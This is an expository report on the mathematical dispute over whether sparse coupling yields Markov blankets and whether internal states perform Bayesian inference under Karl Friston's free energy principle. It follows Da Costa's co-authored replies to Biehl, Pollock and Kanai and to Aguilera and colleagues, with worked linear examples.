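# Lancelot Da Costa in the debate over Markov blankets and the free energy principle

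## The free energy principle and the mathematics behind the dispute

The free energy principle, proposed by the British neuroscientist Karl Friston, is a mathematical account of how things persist. It concerns any system that has a statistical boundary between inside and outside and has settled into a steady pattern of behaviour. Friston claims that the inside of such a system can be described as performing Bayesian inference about the outside, which means revising probabilities about something hidden in the light of evidence. Between 2020 and 2022, two groups of critics found gaps in the derivation. Lancelot Da Costa, a mathematician who wrote his doctorate on the foundations of the principle, co-wrote a response to each group.

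*Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) takes the usual example, a single cell, and sorts the variables of a bacterium and its surroundings into four groups. External states (η) are conditions in the medium around the cell. Sensory states (s) belong to the cell membrane, and active states (a) to structures just beneath it, such as the filaments of the cell's skeleton. Internal states (μ) are what happens deeper inside the cell. The sensory and active states together make up the blanket states (b), and the active and internal states make up the autonomous states (α).

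The grouping is determined by which direct influences are missing. The medium acts directly on the membrane, but not on the filaments or the interior. The interior acts directly on the filaments, but not on the membrane or the medium. The absence of such influences from the equations of motion, especially between internal and external states, is called sparse coupling.

A Markov blanket, by contrast, is defined by probabilities. The blanket states b form one when the internal states μ and external states η are statistically independent once b is known: p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b). Someone who already knew the exact state of the membrane and filaments would learn nothing more about the medium by looking inside the cell.

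Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, set out to give a theory of every "thing" that can be statistically distinguished from other things. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics and hold that, as a mathematical statement, it is not falsifiable. If so, critics would have to find a flaw in its derivation rather than refute it by experiment.

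The objections to the derivation in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) threaten the claim that agents that minimise free energy emerge on their own wherever there is a boundary and a steady state. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai point out that these objections don't affect models that simply assume such an agent from the start. Still, a good deal of work relies on the claim that such agents emerge. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) list theories on which neurons, synapses, bacteria and even plants perform Bayesian inference, and say that these theories draw much of their "intellectual and rhetorical support" from the mathematical core. By their count on Google Scholar, yearly publications on the principle roughly doubled between 2013 and 2017 and doubled again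 by 2020.

### Da Costa and the two exchanges

Da Costa came to the free energy principle from pure mathematics. In his doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) recalls hearing about the principle from a friend at Cambridge and finding it extremely exciting without understanding it. He then took a master's degree in brain science at University College London, where he worked with Friston. During that year he concluded that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous mathematical or physical underpinnings, although Friston's work over the previous decade had brought it much closer to having them. He saw an opening for a mathematician and arranged for joint supervision by Friston and Grigorios Pavliotis, a specialist in stochastic differential equations at Imperial.

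Da Costa began with a view close to the critics', that the foundations of the free energy principle were unfinished, and he thought them worth finishing. One chapter of his thesis adapts *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021), his attempt to state the conditions under which a system's internal states infer the states outside it.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai posted their critique as a preprint in January 2020. They mainly criticized Friston's first full statement of the argument, a 2013 paper called "Life as we know it", but also commented on later versions. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied that February in a preprint, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. The journal Entropy published both the critique and the reply in 2021. In both the preprint and the published version of the reply, Friston, Da Costa and Parr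 write that the critics' observations are all interesting, and that "some are correct and none confound the FEP".

The second exchange began in May 2021, when Aguilera and three co-authors released their preprint. It appeared in Physics of Life Reviews in 2022 and drew several comments. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel wrote one, *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), in April. Conor Heins, then at the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior in Konstanz, and Da Costa posted another, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), in May. The views in Da Costa's two responses are not his alone. He is the second of three authors on the reply to Biehl, Pollock and Kanai and the second of two on the comment on Aguilera.

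### Motion, noise and the steady state

Both sides start from the same equation of motion:

ẋ = f(x) + ω

Here x stands for all the states (η, s, a, μ), ẋ for their rate of change, f for the flow (the predictable part of the motion) and ω for random fluctuations with covariance 2Γ. Because of the noise nobody can predict a single trajectory. But one can imagine a great many copies of the system and ask how they spread out over the possible states. That spread is a probability density, and a standard result, the Fokker–Planck equation, describes how it changes with time:

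∂p/∂t = ∇·(Γ∇p − f p)

When the right-hand side is zero, p is a steady-state density. Each copy of the system keeps moving, but their overall distribution does not change. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of this density, ℑ(x) = −ln p(x). It is low for states the system visits often and high for states it rarely visits.

Given a steady state, one can rewrite the flow in terms of surprisal. In the simplest case, where the matrices Q and Γ are constant,

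f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ

The gradient ∇ℑ points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. The term −Γ∇ℑ is the dissipative flow, which moves towards more probable states and so balances the spreading effect of the noise. The term Q∇ℑ is the solenoidal flow. The matrix Q is antisymmetric (flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign), so Q∇ℑ is always at right angles to ∇ℑ, and the solenoidal flow circulates along lines of equal probability.

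A small example makes the split concrete. Take two variables, let Γ be the identity matrix, and let ℑ = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, leaving out a constant. The steady-state density is then a round, bell-shaped hill centred on zero, and ∇ℑ is just (x₁, x₂). With no solenoidal flow the equations are

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + ω₁
ẋ₂ = −x₂ + ω₂

and each variable drifts back towards zero on its own. Now add a rotation, by putting a number r in the upper right corner of Q and −r in the lower left:

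ẋ₁ = −x₁ + r x₂ + ω₁
ẋ₂ = −x₂ − r x₁ + ω₂

The system now spirals inwards, clockwise if r is positive, while the noise keeps pushing it back out. The density is still the same as before, which can be checked from the net current of probability, f p − Γ∇p. Since ∇p = −p∇ℑ, the dissipative flow cancels the noise term exactly, leaving p Q∇ℑ, or p·(r x₂, −r x₁). This current runs in circles, and p is constant on each circle, so every region gains as much probability as it loses.

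A histogram of the system's past states looks the same whether r is 0 or 100, but a film of the system would look different. Da Costa illustrates this in his thesis with a two-dimensional Gaussian. Purely dissipative motion looks statistically the same when the film is played backwards, whereas circulating motion turns the other way. Living things have rhythms and cycles and stay well away from thermodynamic equilibrium, so a theory of them can't just set Q to zero.

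### Direct influence and statistical dependence

Most of the argument relies on two further matrices. The Jacobian, J, has entries Jᵢₖ = ∂fᵢ/∂xₖ, which measure how strongly state k directly affects the motion of state i. The Hessian, H, contains the second derivatives of surprisal, Hᵢₖ = ∂²ℑ/∂xᵢ∂xₖ, and describes statistical dependence. For a Gaussian density, Hᵢₖ = 0 means that states i and k are independent given all the others.

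The relation between them takes one line of calculus. Written out, the flow is fᵢ = Σⱼ (Q − Γ)ᵢⱼ ∂ℑ/∂xⱼ. Differentiate with respect to xₖ. Because Q and Γ are constant, the derivative touches only ℑ, and

Jᵢₖ = Σⱼ (Q − Γ)ᵢⱼ Hⱼₖ, or in short J = (Q − Γ)H

If Q varies from state to state, extra terms appear. In linear systems with constant noise Q is constant and the density is Gaussian, so the short formula is exact; Biehl and colleagues draw their counterexamples from such systems, and Aguilera and colleagues study them throughout. (The letters differ from paper to paper. Biehl and colleagues write ψ and λ for η and μ, M and U for J and H, and R for −Q. Aguilera and colleagues write y and x for η and μ.)

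Sparse coupling means that some entries of J are zero, while a Markov blanket requires zeros in the block of H that pairs internal with external states. Because J = (Q − Γ)H, a zero in one matrix need not be a zero in the other, which is the basis of the dispute over Markov blankets.

The rotation example already shows half of it. There H is the identity, so x₁ and x₂ are independent, yet the off-diagonal entries of J are r and −r: each variable directly drives the other. For the other half, tilt the hill a little by taking ℑ = (x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²)/2, and set r = ½. Working through the formula gives

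ẋ₁ = −¾x₁ + ω₁
ẋ₂ = −x₁ − (5/4)x₂ + ω₂

Now x₂ has no direct influence on x₁, but the two have a correlation of −½ because x₁ still drives x₂. With only two variables and this kind of noise, removing the influence in both directions does make them independent.

With blanket states in between, the sums get longer. The entry for the influence of external on internal states is

J_μη = (Q_μμ − Γ_μμ)H_μη + Q_μη H_ηη + Q_μs H_sη + Q_μa H_aη

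If the left side is zero, the four terms must sum to zero, but they need not each be zero. H_μη can therefore be nonzero if the solenoidal terms offset it, so internal and external states can have no direct influence on each other and still lack a Markov blanket between them.

### From boundary to inference

The last ingredient is the quantity that gives the principle its name. Suppose each internal state encodes a belief about the outside, in the form of a probability distribution q(η) over external states. This is the variational density. The KL divergence, D, measures how far one distribution is from another; it is never negative, and is zero only when the two are equal. Variational free energy is then surprisal plus a divergence:

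F = ℑ(b, μ) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)]

The first term is the surprisal of the blanket and internal states, with the external states averaged out. The second is the gap between the encoded belief and the correct one, which is the distribution over external states given the blanket. So F is never lower than surprisal, and the two are equal when the belief is correct. Statisticians use F because computing surprisal usually requires an infeasible sum over every possible hidden cause, whereas a convenient choice of q makes F computable.

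Friston and colleagues present the argument for the principle as two moves. The first goes from the blanket to a gradient flow. Assume a steady state and a Markov blanket that arises under sparse coupling, and suppose that certain solenoidal terms vanish. The motion of the autonomous states then depends only on blanket and internal states, and takes the form

f_α = (Q_αα − Γ_αα)∇_α ℑ(b, μ)

In words, the filaments and interior of the cell tend towards states that are less surprising, with some circulation on the way.

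The second step goes from gradient flow to inference. For any given blanket state, there is an average internal state and a distribution over external states. Pairing them makes each average internal state a label for a belief about the outside. The free energy lemma claims that variational free energy, F, can also replace ℑ in the equation above, so that the motion of the autonomous states becomes a descent on F. Researchers dispute whether the lemma holds and whether it would justify talk of inference if it did.

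Friston and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mercury thermometer. The ambient temperature is the external state, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is the sensory state, the mercury's volume is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. Each expected height corresponds to a distribution of ambient temperatures. On their account, the same motion can be described either as mercury responding to heat or as a device measuring the temperature of the room.

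## The reply to Biehl, Pollock and Kanai on what creates a Markov blanket

The critics' first objections come from the difference between J and H. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) distinguish three conditions and ask which imply which.

Condition 1 is sparse coupling. For the four groups it reads:

η̇ = f_η(η, s, a) + ω
ṡ = f_s(η, s, a) + ω
ȧ = f_a(s, a, μ) + ω
μ̇ = f_μ(s, a, μ) + ω

The Jacobian blocks J_ημ, J_sμ, J_aη and J_μη are therefore zero. Condition 2 is the Markov blanket, which for a Gaussian density means H_μη = 0. Condition 3 lets the solenoidal flow circulate within a group of states, such as the sensory states, but not between groups, so Q has no entries linking different groups.

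Observation 1 is that sparse coupling does not imply a Markov blanket, nor a Markov blanket sparse coupling. Observation 2 is that a system can have both and still disobey the simplified equation of motion that Friston's argument goes on to use:

f_μ = (Q_μμ − Γ_μμ)∇_μ ℑ(b, μ)

Under this equation, the internal states respond only to the slope of surprisal in their own direction. The free energy lemma, which the critics also reject as a general claim, starts from this equation. Observation 3 is that Condition 3 affects perception, because it leaves sensory states with no direct influence on internal ones.

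### A sparsely coupled system with no blanket

Appendix A of the critique contains a linear system with one variable in each group. Each variable decays at rate 1, every influence that sparse coupling allows has strength −2/3, and Γ is the identity matrix:

η̇ = −η − ⅔s − ⅔a + ω
ṡ = −⅔η − s − ⅔a + ω
ȧ = −⅔s − a − ⅔μ + ω
μ̇ = −⅔s − ⅔a − μ + ω

Solving for the steady state gives a Gaussian density with the following Hessian, multiplied here by 255 to clear the fractions.

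| | η | s | a | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η | 236 | 127 | 93 | −36 |
| s | 127 | 274 | 206 | 93 |
| a | 93 | 206 | 274 | 127 |
| μ | −36 | 93 | 127 | 236 |

The entry for internal and external states is −36/255, or −12/85, so there is no Markov blanket. (The critics' printed matrix has a sign slip in the external–active entry, which should be +31/85 according to the density.) Even when s and a are known exactly, η and μ still have a correlation of about 0.15.

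The solenoidal terms offset H_μη. With Q_μs = −3/8, Q_μa = 1/8 and Q_μη = 0, the influence of external on internal states is

J_μη = −H_μη + Q_μs H_sη + Q_μa H_aη = (36 − 47.625 + 11.625)/255 = 0

The blanket's failure can also be explained without matrices. The same sensory and active states have influenced η and μ for some time, and both still depend on earlier values of those states. Those earlier values can't be fully recovered from the present values of s and a, so η and μ still share information that the blanket states no longer hold. Friston and colleagues make a related point in their reply, which is that in a system of this kind the future is independent of the past given the present state, but that does not give a Markov blanket within the steady-state density.

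The example also shows that a step in Friston's 2019 monograph is wrong. In an appendix on lemmas and proofs, Friston sets the direct influence between internal and external states to zero and writes it as a sum, with one term containing H_μη and others containing Q. He argues that since Γ is positive definite (there is noise in every direction), H_μη must be zero. In the Appendix A system, Γ is positive definite and the sum is zero, but H_μη is −12/85.

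### A blanket with the wrong equation of motion

For Observation 2, Biehl and Pollock need a system that meets both Condition 1 and Condition 2, and Appendix B provides one. Some of the appendix's intermediate equations do not follow from the printed matrix, but the conclusion still holds when they are recomputed from it. Sensory states then influence internal states with strength 0.35, whereas the simplified equation gives 0.18.

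A simpler system, made up here for illustration, shows where the missing half goes. Let the four variables drive one another in a one-way ring, with Γ again the identity:

η̇ = −η + ½a + ω
ṡ = −s + ½η + ω
μ̇ = −μ + ½s + ω
ȧ = −a + ½μ + ω

This is about the simplest possible loop of perception and action. External states affect sensory states, which affect internal states, which affect active states, which in turn affect external states. The Hessian has 1 on the diagonal, −¼ between neighbours in the loop and 0 between opposite states. Internal and external states are opposite each other, so the Markov blanket is exact, and the coupling is also sparse.

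But the simplified equation gives −μ + ¼s + ¼a for the motion of the internal state, when the true flow is −μ + ½s. It halves the influence of the sensory state and adds an influence from the active state that does not exist. The discrepancy is the solenoidal flow around the ring. Allowing solenoidal flow between the internal and active states, as later versions of the theory do, doesn't remove the discrepancy for any value of Q_μa.

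### What Friston, Da Costa and Parr conceded and defended

Friston and colleagues answer these criticisms under the heading "Observation One" (their own numbering). They accept as "generally true" that neither sparse coupling nor a Markov blanket implies the other. They also accept that early papers never stated that the blanket must arise under sparse coupling, and find much of the critique "completely understandable in light of this omission". They add that the 2019 monograph has not been externally peer reviewed and contains "at least one technical error", which they don't identify. The step from J_μη = 0 to H_μη = 0 is an obvious candidate for this error.

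Their defence is about scope. The free energy principle, they argue, covers only systems that satisfy both conditions, so a system that satisfies one of them is no objection to it. What remains is to find the forms of flow that satisfy both. They propose one in which Q has no entries linking autonomous states to non-autonomous ones:

Q_ηa = Q_ημ = Q_sa = Q_sμ = 0

Circulation is still allowed between external and sensory states, and between active and internal states. Friston and colleagues think both kinds may be common. They suggest the eardrum vibrating with the air as an example of the first, and the pacemaker circuits behind breathing and speech as an example of the second.

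Da Costa and his co-authors describe the critics' examples as counterexamples to this functional form and "not counterexamples that violate the assumptions of the free energy lemma". Their description, in which sensory and active states are conditionally independent, fits Appendix B.

### Testing the defence

The scope argument does succeed against the system in Appendix A. That system has no Markov blanket, so a principle about systems with Markov blankets need not apply to it.

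It is a much weaker answer to Appendix B, where both conditions hold. The principle should apply there according to its stated scope, but the simplified equation still fails. Pointing out that the example doesn't violate the assumptions is no help, because a counterexample is supposed to satisfy the assumptions and break the conclusion. To exclude it, Friston and colleagues need to assume the restriction on Q in addition to the two conditions. A referee for Friston and colleagues was also puzzled by the sentence and asked which counterexample they had in mind.

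The argument for the proposed form also contains a false step. Friston and colleagues take sparse coupling to mean that every row of J contains at least one zero, and say that inspection of J = (Q − Γ)H shows this is possible only if every row of H contains one too. The Appendix A system contradicts this, because each row of its Jacobian contains a zero but its Hessian, in the table above, contains none. (This check is original to this report.) The main text refers to two appendices for a more formal analysis, but the counterexample shows that the general statement about rows is false.

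The proposed form itself is sound, at least in linear systems, and the proof is short. (It too is the present author's own.) Suppose Q has no entries linking autonomous states α to external or sensory states. Γ has none either, because the noise in different states is independent. The influence of external on autonomous states then reduces to a single term:

J_αη = (Q_αα − Γ_αα)H_αη

Sparse coupling makes the left side zero. Suppose the matrix in brackets sent some vector v to zero. Then vᵀQ_αα v − vᵀΓ_αα v = 0. The first term is always zero because Q is antisymmetric, so vᵀΓ_αα v = 0. There is noise in every direction, so v must be 0. The matrix is therefore invertible, and H_αη must be zero. This includes H_μη = 0, which is the Markov blanket. It also includes H_aη = 0, and the same argument applied to J_sμ gives H_sμ = 0. The proof also holds for nonlinear systems if Q and Γ are constant,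 since it works at each point separately.

Sparse coupling therefore produces a Markov blanket once the restriction on Q is in place. The restriction is not necessary, because the one-way ring has an exact blanket despite circulation between sensory and internal states. One also can't tell whether a system meets the restriction just by inspecting its equations of motion. In a linear system Q = Γ + JH⁻¹, so one has to find H before finding Q, and with H one can check for a blanket directly by seeing whether H_μη is zero.

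Friston, Da Costa and Parr narrowed the scope of the principle and successfully defended the narrower version. But the older claim, that a sparsely coupled system at steady state has a Markov blanket and follows the simplified flow, no longer holds, and the two conditions they name as the scope are not enough to replace it. Two years later, Heins and Da Costa also accepted that sparse coupling alone doesn't guarantee a blanket.

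### How sensory states reach internal ones

Observation 3 follows easily from the same algebra. If no flow circulates between groups, the influence of internal on sensory states is J_sμ = (Q_ss − Γ_ss)H_sμ. Sparse coupling sets this to zero, so H_sμ = 0. The influence in the other direction is J_μs = (Q_μμ − Γ_μμ)H_μs, which must also vanish. By the same reasoning, active states lose their direct influence on external states. (The result needs Q_sa = 0, which the critics' printed equation leaves out.) The four groups then form a chain, η – s – a – μ, in which each interacts directly only with its neighbours, so sensory states can influence internal states only through active states.

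Friston and colleagues accept the chain for this special case and rather like it. It matches their drawing of the bacterium, and they suggest it may be ubiquitous wherever coupling is short-range. They then point to their more general form, which allows circulation between internal and active states. There

J_μs = Q_μa H_as

and sensory states can drive internal ones directly. If H_as = −0.4 and Q_μa = ½, for instance, the influence is −0.2. Reversing the circulation makes it +0.2 and leaves the density unchanged. As an answer to Observation 3 this is correct.

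It comes at a price that is easy to miss. In the general form the influences between sensory and active states are

J_as = (Q_aa − Γ_aa)H_as
J_sa = (Q_ss − Γ_ss)H_sa

Both matrices in brackets are invertible, so either both influences vanish or neither does. With one variable in each group and equal noise, the two influences must be exactly equal, so the membrane and the filaments push on each other equally hard. If the senses don't act on the active states, H_as is zero and the senses can't act on the interior either. These constraints exclude the one-way loop from world to senses to interior to action, which is what most people have in mind when they speak of perception and action. Aguilera and colleagues similarly objected that systems meeting all the requirements generally lack the asymmetry one expects of such an interface.

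### From preprint to published reply

Both the reply and the critique changed between February 2020 and August 2021. In a footnote to the preprint of the reply, Friston and colleagues correctly objected that the critics had treated the decomposition of the flow into solenoidal and dissipative parts as valid only for linear systems. A referee of the critique made much the same objection, and Biehl and Pollock corrected the claim in the final version. The objection no longer applied, and the published reply omits it.

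In its place, Friston and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that Q and Γ vary slowly enough with the state of the system to count as constant. A referee for their reply had asked for this caveat and credited the critics with noting it. Every comparison of influences with independences in the reply relies on the formula J = (Q − Γ)H, which gains extra terms if Q and Γ are not constant.

Other revisions were similar. The preprint called the proposed form the "most general or canonical" one and treated circular flows as exceptions to it. The same referee asked what it was the most general with respect to. The published text drops the phrase, presents circular flows as examples of other possible structures, and describes the paper's contribution as a set of conditions "sufficient to ensure a Markov blanket". It also moves the concessions about Observation 1 and the early papers from footnotes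 into the body. The referee had also complained that several papers on Markov blankets lacked a consistent definition of the term, and named one that Da Costa had written with Parr and Friston as an example.

Another referee, a specialist in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics, opposed publication in all three rounds. This referee wanted one simple system worked through with equations, but Friston and colleagues offered a mercury thermometer without equations. Working through that example shows that the request was reasonable. The thermometer can be modelled as a one-way chain in which ambient temperature drives the mercury's temperature, which drives its volume, which drives the height of the column. Each variable has a decay rate of 1, a drive of strength 1 from the one before and its own noise. The present author calculates that, at steady state, ambient temperature and column height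 still have a correlation of about −0.013 once the mercury's temperature and volume are known. This tiny correlation disappears if the height is an exact function of the volume, as it nearly is in a real thermometer. But with lag and noise at every stage, even the example that Friston and colleagues chose has only an approximate Markov blanket.

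## The reply on whether internal states perform Bayesian inference

Even if a system has a Markov blanket and follows the simplified equation of motion, Friston must still show that a flow towards less surprising states leads to internal states that encode beliefs about the outside. Biehl and colleagues raise two objections to this second step of his argument. Their Observation 4 is that the belief required by the free energy lemma may not exist, and Observation 5 is that where it does exist, it can be arbitrarily wrong.

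### What the lemma requires of a belief

The lemma replaces surprisal in the equation of motion with F, which is surprisal plus D, the divergence of the belief q from the correct distribution. The motion stays the same, so the added divergence must have no effect on it. With noise in every direction, the slope of D with respect to the active and internal states must therefore be zero everywhere.

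In Friston's 2013 version, q depends on the current internal state and nothing else. Biehl and colleagues give a system where no such q works. The active state pushes the external state, and there are no other influences:

η̇ = −η + ½a + ω
ṡ = −s + ω
ȧ = −a + ω
μ̇ = −μ + ω

The coupling is sparse, the Markov blanket is exact, and the simplified equation holds. Given the blanket, the external state has mean a/4. If the belief has mean m, the slope of D with respect to a is −(4/17)(m − a/4), which is zero only when m = a/4. But m can depend only on μ, which has no connection to a.

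An internal state cut off from everything else is a rather trivial counterexample. In another of their systems, the internal state drives the active state, which drives the external state. This system follows the later equation of motion, which allows circulation between internal and active states. The external mean given the blanket is then −a/3, and a belief that depends on μ alone can't match that either. The problem arises in these linear systems whenever the correct belief depends on the active state.

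Biehl and colleagues consider letting q depend on the sensory and active states too, but reject the idea. This dependence would make the lemma trivially true, since q could be set equal to the correct distribution. Statisticians often leave the data out of their notation for q, but they are fitting q to one fixed data set. Here the "data" keep changing, partly because the internal states influence the active ones.

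### A belief that never changes

For Observation 5 the critics use a chain in which neighbours influence each other with strength ½:

η̇ = −η + ½s + ω
ṡ = −s + ½η + ½a + ω
ȧ = −a + ½s + ½μ + ω
μ̇ = −μ + ½a + ω

Because Γ is the identity matrix, there is no solenoidal flow. The chain therefore satisfies both conditions on coupling and independence, and the extra restriction on Q that Friston, Da Costa and Parr proposed, so it can't be dismissed as out of scope.

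Given the blanket, the external state has mean s/2 and variance 1. Now let q be a Gaussian with variance 1 and a fixed mean m, whatever the internal state happens to be. Then

D = ½(m − s/2)²

This doesn't contain a or μ, so the slopes are zero and the lemma holds. If m = 0, the divergence is s²/8, which is 0.5 at s = 2 and 12.5 at s = 10. However, s = 10 is more than six standard deviations from the mean, and the average divergence is only 0.3. But m can be any number, so a fixed belief that the external state is near 100 also satisfies the lemma, with a divergence of 5,000 at s = 0.

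Friston argued in his 2013 proof that zero slopes mean the divergence is at its minimum, and that the belief must therefore equal the correct distribution. Biehl and colleagues find two mistakes in this argument: a quantity that doesn't vary with a or μ has no minimum in those directions, and the minimum of a divergence need not be zero.

The chain supports a stronger conclusion than the one they draw, though the derivation here is the present author's. If m can depend on the internal state μ, the slope of D with respect to μ is m′(μ)(m − s/2). The original lemma requires this slope to be zero for every value of s, so m′ must be zero. Among Gaussian beliefs of variance 1, the only ones that satisfy the lemma in this system therefore ignore the internal state, and it is hard to call that inference.

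### Exact and approximate inference

Friston and colleagues discuss Observation 5 under their own headings "Observation Two" and "Observation Three". They accept that the divergence can be arbitrarily large and call this "unremarkable". Statisticians use variational free energy as an upper bound on surprisal, which requires only that the divergence is never negative.

They then offer two ways to interpret the flow. The first, exact inference, stipulates that q is the correct distribution, so D is zero. They admit that this leaves open how internal states encode the distribution. The second, approximate inference, assumes a particular form for q, such as a Gaussian whose mean depends on the internal state. In that case q may not match the correct distribution, so D may not be zero.

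Friston and colleagues argue that the size of the gap between F and ℑ doesn't matter if the gap is constant, because adding a constant to a function doesn't change its slope. A system descending F would then move exactly as it does when descending ℑ. They say that nothing guarantees a constant gap, and point out that if one could compute the gap, one could compute surprisal directly and would have no use for F. In practice, people choose q to keep the gap small, which limits how much it can vary.

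The point about constants is correct, but it doesn't support the inferential reading. A belief stuck at 100 passes the test in the chain because the size of the gap doesn't affect the motion, so the equation of motion can't be evidence that the belief is accurate. If the gap varies, the free energy equation is only approximate, and the reply gives no bound on the error.

Under Observation Three they weaken their position further. They write that the principle is not the claim that self-organisation minimises variational free energy, only that it "can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference". This is much weaker than the lemma's claim, and it fits poorly with their description of free energy elsewhere in the paper as a Lyapunov function for the expected flow, meaning a quantity that never increases along it.

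### Beliefs carried by averages

Friston and colleagues' main defence is that, in newer versions of the theory, beliefs are encoded by the *expected* internal state given the blanket, written here as μ̄(b), rather than by the internal state at any moment. Observation 4 assumes the older version, so they say it can be "discounted". They concede that the 2013 paper did not specify this.

They also say that the critics overlooked the newer definition. That is unfair to the text published in 2021, in which Biehl and colleagues discuss the definition and agree that Observations 4 and 5 don't apply to it. They object that it amounts to a different theory, and that Friston's later papers cite the 2013 one as if nothing had changed.

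They also object to the new version. The expected internal state μ̄ is a function of the blanket, so one can calculate it from the sensory states s and active states a without observing the internal state. They appeal to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Here it implies that the actual internal state can't carry more information about μ̄ than the blanket does. They therefore question why the internal states should be said to encode the belief when the sensory and active states fix it completely.

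In the chain, μ̄ = a/2 has variance 0.6, and the actual internal state scatters around it with variance 1. Anyone who observes the active state therefore knows the belief exactly, but μ̄ accounts for only about 38% of the variance of the internal state. The distinction between μ̄ and the internal state would hardly matter if the scatter were tiny, a case Biehl and colleagues allow for, but the definition of a Markov blanket doesn't require the scatter to be tiny.

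Friston and colleagues accept that inference emerges "only in expectation" and regard this as ordinary. They note that neuroscientists routinely average many brain responses to the same stimulus. But experimenters average to remove noise, and doing so doesn't establish whether the brain, on a single occasion, holds the belief that the average represents.

### When the inside can stand for the outside

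For μ̄ to encode a belief about the outside, there must be a function that maps each value of μ̄ to a single expected external state, η̄(b). Friston and colleagues write as though the blanket supplied this function. In their thermometer example, they say that the temperature and volume of the mercury give a "well-defined mapping" between the expected height of the column and the distribution of ambient temperatures.

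The critics' chain has the same layout as the thermometer, and no such function exists there. The expected internal state is a/2 and the expected external state is s/2. Hold a at 0 and move s from 0 to 2: μ̄ stays at 0 while η̄ goes from 0 to 1. (This check, and the others under this heading, are the present author's own.)

Da Costa had worked out exactly when the function exists. In *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, he, Friston, Heins and Pavliotis show that two blanket states with the same expected internal state must also have the same expected external state. For a Gaussian density this becomes a condition on the Hessian:

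ker H_μb ⊂ ker H_ηb

The kernel, ker, of a matrix is the set of vectors it sends to zero. The condition is therefore that any change in the blanket that leaves μ̄ unchanged must also leave η̄ unchanged. The chain does not meet this condition, because changing s alone changes η̄ but not μ̄.

A chain with lag and noise at every stage, like the thermometer model above, fails too. In that model, the expected column height is about 0.66a − 0.05s and the expected ambient temperature is about 0.35s − 0.03a, so neither determines the other. A real thermometer works because the volume of the mercury follows its temperature so closely that s and a hardly ever vary separately. The blanket states that actually occur, which are the only ones that matter, therefore lie almost on a single line.

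The failure extends beyond odd examples. The restriction on Q that Friston, Da Costa and Parr proposed rescues the first step of the argument but removes the function that the second step needs. Under this restriction, internal states are independent of sensory states s, and external states are independent of active states a, given the rest. The expected internal state then depends only on a, and the expected external state η̄ depends only on s. If s and a can vary separately, no function maps the expected internal state to η̄ unless η̄ is constant, in which case there is nothing to infer. This holds however many internal variables are added.

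The function does exist in the one-way ring used earlier. There, μ̄ and η̄ are both (s + a)/4, so each expected internal state equals its external counterpart. But the simplified equation of motion fails in this ring.

One could use an approximate function instead. In the chain, the best linear estimate of the external mean from μ̄ is ⅔μ̄. A belief with that mean and variance 1 has an average divergence of about 0.17, compared with 0.3 for the fixed belief at 0, so μ̄ carries some information about the outside. With this approximation, however, the free energy equation no longer describes the motion. At s = 2, a = 0 and μ = 0, the true flow of the internal state is zero, whereas descent on F would increase the state at a rate of ⅔.

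### The average of a rate of change

Aguilera and colleagues raise an objection that applies even if the function exists. Friston and colleagues describe internal states as performing inference because the average flow of those states follows a gradient. Aguilera and colleagues reply that this flow is the average of a rate of change, but belief updating requires the rate of change of an average.

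In the chain, the average flow of the internal states differs from the rate of change of their expected value. Across all copies of the system whose blanket is now at s = 2 and a = 2, the internal states average 1, and the flow −μ + ½a averages zero. In a typical copy, with μ = 1, the active state is falling at a rate of ½, apart from noise, so the expected internal state, a/2, is falling at ¼. The free energy argument concerns the average flow, which in this chain is zero for every blanket state, because μ̄ is always where the slope of surprisal is zero. Aguilera and colleagues find the same for external states in weakly coupled systems without circulation between groups. According to them, Friston's 2019 monograph and a 2020 paper by Parr, Da Costa and Friston use a single symbol for both quantities.

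They also simulated the difference in a system with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, with random couplings of ±0.1 and a noise level of 0.1. They tracked the expected external state as the blanket moved and compared it with a variable driven only by the average flow. That variable drifted like a random walk, while the expected state did not. Cutting the noise to 0.001 and removing the blanket's influence on the external states, which should have favoured the theory, produced a similar divergence. Adding up rates over time lets small errors accumulate, so the plots make the mismatch look worse than it is at any one moment. But the formulas themselves differ, because the rate of change of the expected state includes the noise in the blanket and the average flow does not.

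Aguilera and colleagues also consider the weaker claim that systems perform inference only on average. Their first objection is technical, that the function linking expected states doesn't link average flows, so the theory needs a new one, which they derive for linear systems. Their more serious objection is that the average flow can point down the free energy gradient without anything in the system descending it. They compare this to saying that a population of organisms maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what a particular animal with a particular history will do next.

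An appendix gives a two-variable example in which an external state y and a blanket state b spiral in to zero. At b = 1, the expected value of y is about 0.05. The average flow of y is about +1.15, which suggests that y is moving away from zero, but its expected value is shrinking. The example has strong solenoidal flow between y and b. Because y drives b, sparse coupling requires b to be a sensory state, and the form of flow that Friston, Da Costa and Parr proposed allows circulation between external and sensory states. Only the stricter version, with no circulation between groups, excludes the example. The two quantities also differ in the chain, which has no solenoidal flow.

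The principle's defenders accept much of the criticism. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel agree that the flow of the most likely state was ambiguous in earlier papers and call the critics' results accurate. They argue that Aguilera and colleagues misread how the gradients and minima of surprisal relate to those of free energy, and that the results do not undermine the principle. Heins, writing alone in *Particular flows and attracting sets* (2022), agrees with the critics that the flow of internal states does not generally point along free energy gradients. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), also a single-author paper, Sakthivadivel finds the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle, and proposes restating it in terms of whole paths through time instead of densities over states.

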